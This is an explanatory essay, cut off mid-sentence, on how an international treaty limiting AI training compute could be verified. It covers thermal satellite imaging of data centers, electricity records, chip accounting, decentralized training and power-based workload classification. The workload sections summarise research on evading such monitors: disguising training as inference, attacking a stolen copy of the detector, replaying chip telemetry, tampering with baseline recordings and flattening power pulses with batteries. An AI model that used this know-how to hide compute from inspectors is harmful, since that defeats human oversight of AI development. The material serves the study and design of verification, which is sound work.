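Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so unlike ordinary cameras, which rely on reflected sunlight, they also work at night. They may also distinguish a running cooling unit from an idle one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since chips that run constantly need constant cooling.

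Until recently, most thermal images available to outsiders were too coarse for this. Sensors on the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 meters, so one pixel may cover a data hall, its coolers and the parking lot. The London company SatVu offers images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, enough to pick out groups of cooling units. According to SatVu's *High fidelity thermal intelligence from space*, HotSat-1 launched in 2023 and proved the technology before its camera failed, HotSat-2 launched in March 2026 and began commercial service in June, and HotSat-3 launched in October. With two satellites, SatVu can photograph any place on earth every day or two.

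The best-known example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) released as evidence that the company could tell the active parts of a site from the dormant ones. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took the image. UP42's *SatVu*, a sales page for the newer images, shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a piece aimed at investors, claims that the company can often detect a site starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. The piece gives no error rate for this and no method for converting temperatures into megawatts.

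That conversion would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that HotSat-2 records only mid-wave infrared. Scientists measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface by comparing two longer wavelengths, which lets them correct for water vapor in the air. A single band is better suited to showing that one cooler is warmer than its neighbor. Cooling towers add another difficulty because they shed much of their heat by evaporating water, so they can release many megawatts without becoming very hot.

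The Uruguayan journalism project Amenaza Roboto used older and coarser satellite data to study a 12 MW data center in the city of Pando, in an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. It used about 33,000 Landsat temperature readings to compare the years before construction with the years of operation. Two nearby buildings without servers, a post office depot and a textile warehouse, served as controls. The site had become 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. Most of the increase came from replacing vegetation with buildings and pavement, and the project's statistical model attributed only 0.32°C to the servers and their cooling.

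A larger Japanese study found even less. As Harper (2026) reports in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, Jiawei Jing and colleagues examined 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centers near Tokyo. By day, the sites became about 2°C cooler because their roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the temperature directly over the buildings barely changed. In drier climates, the researchers found some warming at night, but it began during construction, before any servers were installed.

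Both studies looked for warmer ground. A treaty monitor would instead look for warm cooling units, which a 3.5-meter image might show even if the ground had not warmed. The results still count against using coarse thermal images for this, because the Uruguayan team needed years of data to detect a third of a degree of warming, and a forbidden training run might last only a month.

Sharper thermal images taken from drones have given clearer results. *Beyond the Visual*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes four 52 MW units at a site called Red Oak that all looked finished. Thermal images showed that two were running, and SynMax concluded that the other two had not started. But drones have to fly close to the site, so a monitor would need permission or would have to trespass.

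Ordinary photographs can sometimes reveal activity too. Satellite cameras often record the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan can leave colored fringes. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts the site's computing capacity as zero because only a few fans had fringes and construction was still going on. Spinning fans show that a cooling system is on, but engineers may only be testing it.

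### A weak signal that lasts for years

A data center whose equipment draws 1 GW gives off heat at a rate of about 10⁹ watts. The light from a one-kiloton nuclear explosion peaks at about 4 × 10¹² watts, so the explosion is

4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 4,000

times as powerful at its peak. For a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which gives off about 10 MW according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the ratio is 400,000.

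In 70 minutes, the 1 GW site releases as much energy as the whole one-kiloton explosion, and in a day it releases more than the Hiroshima bomb did. But it releases this energy steadily, mostly as warm or moist air that mixes with its surroundings. A square kilometer of ground in full sun also receives about 1 GW, which helps to explain why roof color could matter more than the servers under the roof in the Japanese study.

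Steady heat is also much less distinctive than a double flash. Large factories and power stations give off heat all day too, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that aluminum smelters and desalination plants need about as much power as large data centers. The Rockdale bitcoin mine is an even closer match because it is a building full of chips with coolers on the roof. Analysts can usually rule out a smelter, but they do so by its shape in photographs, not by its heat.

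The data center's great disadvantage, from the point of view of anyone hiding it, is that it stays where it is. Vela had less than a second to record an explosion. Suppose that cloud spoils 70 percent of attempts to photograph a data center and that a satellite passes every two days. During a 30-day training run it has 15 chances, and the probability that all of them fail is

0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. Cloudy days tend to come together, so the real risk is higher, but construction gives analysts another year or two of chances before the run begins.

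Repeated images also let analysts correct their mistakes. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that on 7 March 2026, four of the site's eight buildings had roofs but showed no confirmed sign of operating, and Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 421 MW. It has since raised the figure to 824 MW. If its analysts misjudged when a building opened, they can check the next image or order a sharper one.

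Several companies sell detailed satellite photographs of data centers, whereas one government controlled the Vela data. A government accused of breaking a limit could therefore commission its own photographs, and journalists could check both sides. But SatVu's terms forbid passing its products to anyone from China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Syria or Iran, so under a treaty between the United States and China, China would need another source of sharp thermal images.

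## Finding data centers that nobody has declared

Epoch AI measures data centers it already knows about. A treaty monitor would also have to look for ones that no company has announced and no government has reported. Searches miss some sites even in the United States, where few owners have much reason to hide them. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases. It also said that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

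*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, examines how small a hidden site can be before monitors can no longer find it. The paper estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. China's land area is almost five billion times as large. The building would cover about 20 pixels in the free Sentinel-2 images, too few to show what is on its roof, so a searcher would need sharper images of every plausible place.

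Searching for hidden data centers, unlike measuring a known site, would also require a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose ten hidden data centers stand among a million large buildings, and analysts wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. They would flag about 10,000 buildings, of which at most ten would be data centers.

The closest nuclear counterpart to an undeclared data center is the underground test, which the 1963 treaty left out partly because its tremors looked like an earthquake's. A small data center is similarly easy to mistake for a hotel or a refrigerated warehouse. Seismologists could at least give inspectors a list of doubtful events to choose from, because every explosion they detected happened at a definite time and in a roughly known area. A hidden data center produces no such event, so monitors have no list to start from. But the building stays in place for years, which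 gives them time to find it. If a treaty on AI training also requires governments to declare every data center above a certain size, an undeclared one of that size is a violation regardless of what it computes.

### How visibility depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a 10 MW data center, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, to use tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled plant, since this equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Such equipment is unusually large for a building of 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cooling tower on a small building is therefore a useful clue, but it isn't enough to identify a data center. The country has several million commercial buildings, so 3 percent is still more than 100,000, and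 analysts would have to distinguish a data center's towers from the smaller rooftop models on most of these.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 1 MW. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that stand on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same equipment. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and is cooled by units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside of the building.

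The evidence that satellites can find data centers as small as 10 MW comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to recognize them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This is weak evidence for a precise limit. With no test cases between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to rule out that better images or more patient analysts would improve the results. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The true limit could also be higher, because their estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. They conclude that if a state tried to hide one,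 monitors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### Which limits satellites could help to enforce

A 10 MW detection limit is useful only if a forbidden training run needs a site that large. The answer depends on the compute threshold, and the proposals for an international agreement differ by a factor of a thousand:

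- Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, under a coalition led by the United States and China.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), set the limit at 10²⁵.
- Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, both set it at 10²⁷ and would require a license above 10²⁵.

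Epoch AI rates one H100-equivalent at about 1.975 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which is about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic long standard in training. If a site with 10,000 of them achieves 40 percent of that speed, it performs

10,000 × 1.975 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP per day,

and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. Other sizes and limits scale in proportion.

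| | 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) | 10,000 (10 MW) | 100,000 (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance from above | Ordinary air conditioning | Chillers like a hotel's | Cooling plant too large for the building | A large industrial site |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 days | 15 days | 1.5 days | 3.5 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 years | 146 days | 15 days | 1.5 days |
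| Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | 400 years | 40 years | 4 years | 146 days |

Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not the stricter limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁴. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year at a single site, a developer would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents, four times the number at which satellites can identify a site by its cooling equipment. A developer could break the 10²⁵ limit in five months, or the 10²⁴ limit in two weeks, at a site that looks like a hotel from above. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that is roughly the lowest limit that satellites could help to enforce for runs of up to a year.

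Satellites would still have some value under the stricter limits. A developer who avoided large sites would need 146 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP instead of a day and a half, which would give informants and intelligence agencies more time to notice.

The times also depend on how the treaty counts operations. At 16-bit precision, every figure in the table would double, so negotiators would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

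Some of the proposals also limit computing speed, which is closer to what a satellite can estimate. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second corresponds to about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, which satellites could easily detect. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is ten times lower, at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, which falls in the gap in Clymer's evidence. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. That threshold is consistent with their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s would need two and a half years to reach. Enforcing it, however, would require inspectors and sales records.

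### Why the required site keeps shrinking

Monitors of nuclear tests gradually became able to detect smaller explosions, and weapons designers did not shrink their tests as quickly as AI developers are shrinking the data center needed to train a model of a given ability. Better chips and algorithms cut its size to roughly a third each year.

Better chips provide more compute per megawatt, as Google's data center in Omaha shows. Epoch AI estimates that it now has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By July 2028, Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Compute per megawatt would therefore grow 2.7 times in two years, or about 1.6 times a year. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give the same rate for chips in general in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,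 but they also took it from Epoch AI, so this is not independent confirmation.

The amount of cooling equipment depends on a site's power, so the smallest site that satellites can recognize should stay at about 10 MW even as the computing that fits in 10 MW grows. At Omaha's current average computing per megawatt, a 10 MW site would hold 8,400 H100-equivalents and take almost five years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At the 2028 average, it would hold 22,900 and take 21 months. These averages include Google's older chips. Epoch AI expects the fifth Omaha building to reach about 5,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and a 10 MW site with that equipment would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months. Even the most permissive proposals would then be close to the limit of what satellites can help enforce, at least against a developer with the newest chips.

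Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites in *The Closing Window* (2026). At the slow end, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ next year. At the fast end, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which a hotel-like site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform in about eight months.

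Combining the two trends gives a rough idea of how long satellites would remain useful. If chips improve 1.6 times a year and algorithms 3 times, the power needed to train a given capability in a given time falls by a factor of

1.6 × 3 = 4.8 per year.

A run that needs a 100 MW site today would need 10 MW in about 18 months. If algorithms become 60 times more efficient each year, that drop would take six months.

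Better chips let a developer break an unchanged limit from a smaller building, while better algorithms, as Daley warned, let developers reach dangerous capabilities without exceeding the limit. The treaty would then have to lower the limit, eventually so far that satellites could not help detect violations. Barnett therefore argues that governments would also have to restrict research into more efficient training if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. That restriction would be difficult to verify, since a research program may consist of a few people with a modest number of chips.

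However, Scher and Thiergart note that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the most capable models at any given time may still come from the largest sites. This would reassure a government that only wanted to stop a rival from taking the lead. It would not help if the danger came from an ability such as designing a biological weapon, which would become dangerous at some level regardless of what the leading models could do.

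### One training run in many buildings

All these times are for a model trained in one place. The chips in a normal training run exchange their adjustments after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates in a footnote that training a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

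Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way around this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for as many as 500 steps. If *θ* stands for the parameters that all the sites started with and *θₘ* for those that site *m* ends up with, the site sends out only the difference,

Δₘ = *θ* − *θₘ*.

A central program averages the differences from all the sites, treats the average as one large adjustment to *θ*, and sends the result back for the next round. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send one five-hundredth of the data they would send if they exchanged after every step. Later versions round the differences to 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 and send them in pieces while training continues.

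The method needs extra computation because copies of the model that train separately drift apart. According to Epoch AI, a developer using eight sites instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation for an equally good model. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) draws a more favorable conclusion from the same underlying study, by Charles and colleagues. The method works better as models grow, and in some settings it beat ordinary training. A very large model trained at a few sites may therefore need less than 1.5 times the computation.

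Small companies have used such methods to train models over the public internet. Training Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the computers alternated between 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of exchanging results. By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much as the largest conventional runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for conventional runs. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips.

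A decentralized training network could already exceed the strictest proposed threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that rate it would pass the threshold in 13 days, without a data center that anyone could photograph.

A government with its own data centers could use fewer, larger sites with better connections, so research by large companies is more relevant to that case.

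- *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow links, the largest such model its developers knew of. (The number of parameters does not give the size of the run, which also depends on how much text the model processed.)
- *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which sites no longer wait for one another. If one breaks down or falls behind, the others carry on. The resulting models, with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.
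- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run with the same method in which developers trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

These models are small by current standards, and none of the results shows that the method works at 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI thinks training at that scale is technically feasible, and companies have ordinary reasons to make it work. Google developed its version mainly because hardware failures keep interrupting very large clusters. Another reason is that it is difficult to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* addresses this with a hypothetical 10 GW run spread across a dozen sites. Each site would average more than 800 MW and be easy to see, but the same software could coordinate much smaller ones.

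Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, below the size at which Clymer's classifier was reliable. On Epoch AI's trend, dividing a run among 20 sites would require about 1.8 times as much computation, so a run equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 260 days instead of 146. Scher and Thiergart regard a 30 percent increase in cost as well within the budget of a state that wanted to cheat. An 80 percent increase might be too. If dividing a run works at this scale, satellites alone could not enforce any of the proposed limits against a state that already had the chips.

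Dividing the run also gives monitors more chances. If each site had a 10 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that monitors would find at least one of the 20 would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

If monitors had a 2 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, and those chances were independent, they would have a 33 percent chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one informant might know about all 20 sites, and a weakness in the monitors' method might hide them all.

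Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins. The second option would make monitoring more intrusive, because it would cover universities and small companies. Internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but Barnett thinks a competent adversary might evade detection.

### Electricity records

A data center that trains a model draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less when they are empty. Utilities could search their records for customers with high, steady consumption. Such a search would not depend on the building's shape or the weather, so it could reveal some sites that photographs miss.

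Koopmanschap and Barten find that electricity use, like satellite imagery, becomes less useful for identifying data centers as they get smaller. At 10 MW, the utility would notice the customer but would have to distinguish it from smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and other data centers. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which was probably too low. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. At 1 MW, similar customers also include supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW they number in the millions.

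The records are most useful when combined with images. If images flag 1 percent of a million buildings and electricity records also flag 1 percent, chance alone should lead both to flag only about 100 of the same buildings. The real number would be higher because some other buildings resemble data centers in both respects. A cold store, for instance, has large cooling units and uses power all night.

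Unlike satellite monitoring, this method needs the help of the country under suspicion, because that country's utilities hold the records. A government could demand the records to look for violations by its own companies, but to look for violations by a rival it would have to negotiate access and then decide whether to believe what it received.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should concentrate on chips and treat the search for data centers as a supplement. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI, so a search would mostly find data centers that do other work. It is also easier to follow chips from the factory, which is the IAEA's approach rather than Vela's, than to find them once they are installed.

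Outsiders can trace most advanced AI chips to their owners using sales records and company reports. Epoch AI did this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of its data. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers.

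Such totals limit the size of any secret cluster, because it can't contain more chips than are missing from the accounts. This holds even if its owner hides it well or spreads it across many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

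A million chips is a very loose bound, because that many chips as fast as an H100 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 15 days. Monitors would have to account for 99.95 percent of the world's chips to lower the bound to 10,000, the size at which satellites begin to be useful. The bound is also pessimistic, since one owner would have to have collected every missing chip to reach it.

In another way, the bound is too optimistic. Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where it is, and a government could use chips that belong to a known company in its own country. The bound therefore holds only if someone also checks that the traced chips are where their owners say they are.

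New chips are much easier to account for than old ones, because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-speed memory and on the Dutch company ASML, which alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitors could follow every chip from the factory to a registered data center, and that in the worst case governments could halt production. Monitors would then only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

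That would also remove one of the trends that favor a cheater, because a hidden stock of old chips would not become more efficient. Better algorithms would still make those chips more useful. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do two years from now what would take 90,000 today.

According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, so a first count is feasible. Barnett expects counting to become harder as chips spread to more owners and countries. Smuggled chips may leave no formal sales records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect. Some chips may also be in military data centers, which a government might not let anyone count even if it was keeping the agreement.

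## Telling what a data center is computing

Monitors who had found every large data center and counted its chips would still have to work out whether the chips were doing forbidden training, permitted training or inference. A nuclear flash did not pose this problem, because the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

Workload classification means inferring the kind of computation from measurements such as power draw or network traffic. In 2026 several experiments showed that it can work well on individual chips. All of them used sensors inside or beside the chip rather than measurements from outside a data center.

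### How training differs from inference

Training and inference need similar amounts of power, but the power for inference varies more randomly, according to the engineering review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

Training also draws power in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. The chips calculate adjustments to the model at high power, then draw about 30 percent less while they exchange them. All the chips in a run do this together, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls. Inference has no such shared rhythm because the software keeps adding new requests to each batch and removing finished ones.

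Network traffic also differs, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange these adjustments. A group of chips that answers questions may exchange a lot of data with each other, but only text has to enter and leave the group.

These differences are clearest when a site does only one kind of work, but some training includes inference. For example, a model that learns from problems with checkable answers has to generate answers before they can be checked.

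A meter must take at least two readings a second to follow the pulse. SatVu's thermal satellites can photograph a site only once every day or two, and a utility's billing records usually average consumption over 15 minutes or more, so both would miss it. At best, a thermal satellite could estimate the site's total heat, which may be much the same for training and inference.

### Experiments on single chips

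Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did work unrelated to AI. Their software then distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy in recordings of models that were new to it. The most recognizable part of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters.

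They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned the other three. The software caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with training that changes only a small fraction of the parameters, and the software caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time. A rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

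Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, replaced the probe with nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was also more than 99 percent accurate on each chip model left out of its training data.

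Rahman and Tajdari then played five rounds of attack and defense. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the detection software and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After the defenders retrained the software on similar attacks, it caught 43 to 87 percent of attacks it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari call the theft of the software a disaster scenario, but a treaty between rival states would have to account for it. Their method also relies on readings that pass through the operator's software, which could replay old readings from permitted work. Preventing that would require tamper-resistant hardware.

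The software can also mistake permitted work for training when that work is unfamiliar. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings. The version hardened against disguises classified every recording of a chip reading users' prompts, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The other version made this mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but it completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip.

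Kimpson therefore tested another approach, which Scher and Thiergart had described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The monitor first records the power signature of each kind of work the operator has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the chip does anything else. It needs no examples of forbidden work. In the main test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

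That is a very good result for one chip running one small model. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, but nobody has tried this at scale. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

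The weak point is the original recording of permitted work, about 28 minutes long, which Kimpson used to set the alarm threshold. Adding just 90 seconds of training to the recording raised the threshold enough to hide the training run that shared a chip with inference, and no false alarms revealed the tampering. The monitor still caught ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it only with ordinary training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings and repeat them on several days. In an exploratory check, a monitor that used a single session as its reference flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

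Arms control specialists know this problem from proposals to identify warheads by comparing them with a template. The comparison is useful only if the template came from a real warhead.

### One meter for the whole site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham propose putting one meter on a site's electricity supply, which would be much less intrusive than putting a probe on every chip, with thousands of devices inside the servers. Their software tracks the repeating fluctuations in power use that training causes, even as they speed up and slow down, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

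These results come from simulated power data. The model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and did not check it against real recordings. They plan to test the method on many chips at once but do not yet have the equipment.

In the simulations, the best disguise made the pulse irregular by varying the amount of work between exchanges. It hid 73 percent of five-minute periods from the monitor, but the monitor still caught 87 percent of the runs over a full day. In a small real experiment, training with the disguise needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. A government that badly wanted a secret model might accept the extra computation and the risk of being caught.

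Batteries between the meter and the chips could be a better way to hide training. If they charged and discharged in time with the pulse, the meter would show a flat load and training would not slow down. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this. They note that operators may install such equipment anyway, because rapid swings in demand are a problem for the grid. Inspectors could put the meter between the batteries and the chips, but if the batteries were inside the server racks, the meter would have to go there too.

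The meter would also detect pulses that don't come from training. On one real chip, for example, the power-management system produced a ripple about every two or three seconds. Even a correct detection would not show that a training run was forbidden, because runs below the compute threshold are allowed.

### Can a power meter measure the amount of computation?

A meter records total energy, which isn't enough to calculate exactly how much computation took place because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's older A100 chip in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found a range of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending on the number format and the values being processed. Even for 16-bit arithmetic, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

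An operator could do the declared work as cheaply as possible and let inspectors assume that it had been expensive. The difference is available for hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty about idle power) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

Suppose the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion operations per second. The power used by that work is uncertain by about 143 watts, and the chip's idle power by another 41, for a total of 184 watts. The hidden operations that use the least energy, in 8-bit arithmetic, take 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them per second. That is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The hidden work could fill all the chip's remaining time without being detectable from the meter.

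This bound is deliberately pessimistic, because the least demanding hidden operations were multiplications by zero, which would train nothing. But the researchers also constructed an actual schedule that hid 0.41 times the chip's capacity. With the strongest extra restrictions they considered, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions, the bound fell to 0.059.

If the same fraction, 0.059, held at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a power meter could miss about 10²³ FLOP a day, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 100 days. The meter is therefore much more useful alongside detailed records of what the chips did.

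### Accounting for every chip

Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of such records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a trace of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information to show how training had produced it. Inspectors would compare the traces with the developer's information. They would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling them.

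Scher and Thiergart describe a broader version called compute accounting. Inspectors first visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The operator then records what each chip does, and inspectors check enough of the records to show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden run.

For example, 10,000 H100-equivalents provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. A 10²⁵ FLOP run needs about 146,000 chip-days if the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed. If inspectors could confirm that at least 154,000 chip-days went to other work, too little would remain to complete the run that month. They would also have to carry the unexplained chip-days forward, since the operator could continue the run in the next month or at another site.

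This calculation works only if the operator cannot rewrite the records after learning which ones the inspectors will check. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can prevent that. Any change to the file gives a different code, but the code does not reveal what the file contains. If the operator hands over the hashes before the inspectors choose which records to check, the inspectors can later tell whether those records have been changed, and the operator does not have to disclose any records in advance.

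Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) applies this idea to existing data centers. In this draft design, optical splitters copy the traffic on the site's network cables, and simple devices calculate hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the building, and the operator can check them on the way out. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator must bring the corresponding data to a sealed room at the site, where each side's computers examine it, and only their verdict leaves the room.

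The splitters contain no electronics, so both governments could inspect them fully. Chips are very hard to trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design does not cover undeclared sites, which would need other methods. It is also easier to apply to inference, which has a clear input and output, than to training, in which thousands of chips affect one another's results.

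### Rerunning a random sample

A record may match its hash and still be false, because the operator could have invented it before committing to it. Inspectors would therefore rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they check at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an operator secretly trains a 10²⁵ FLOP model over a year at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and hides the run with false records. The site can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so if each record accounts for the same amount of computation, 4 percent of the records would have to be false. At a site ten times as large, 0.4 percent would have to be false.

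| Records checked in the year | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 300 | more than 99.9 percent | 70 percent |
| 750 | more than 99.9 percent | 95 percent |

The number of checks has to increase with the size of the site because the treaty limits the absolute amount of computation. If each record covered one hour on an eight-chip server, rerunning 750 records a year would still take only 6,000 of the larger site's roughly 876 million chip-hours. If a rerun exposed a false record only half the time, inspectors would need about 1,500 reruns a year.

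Training is harder to divide up because each step depends on results from all the chips. To check a step, inspectors would need a copy of the model saved just before it, and a small cluster would take much longer to repeat the step.

The main technical objection to reruns is that real systems often do not produce exactly the same result twice. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits,

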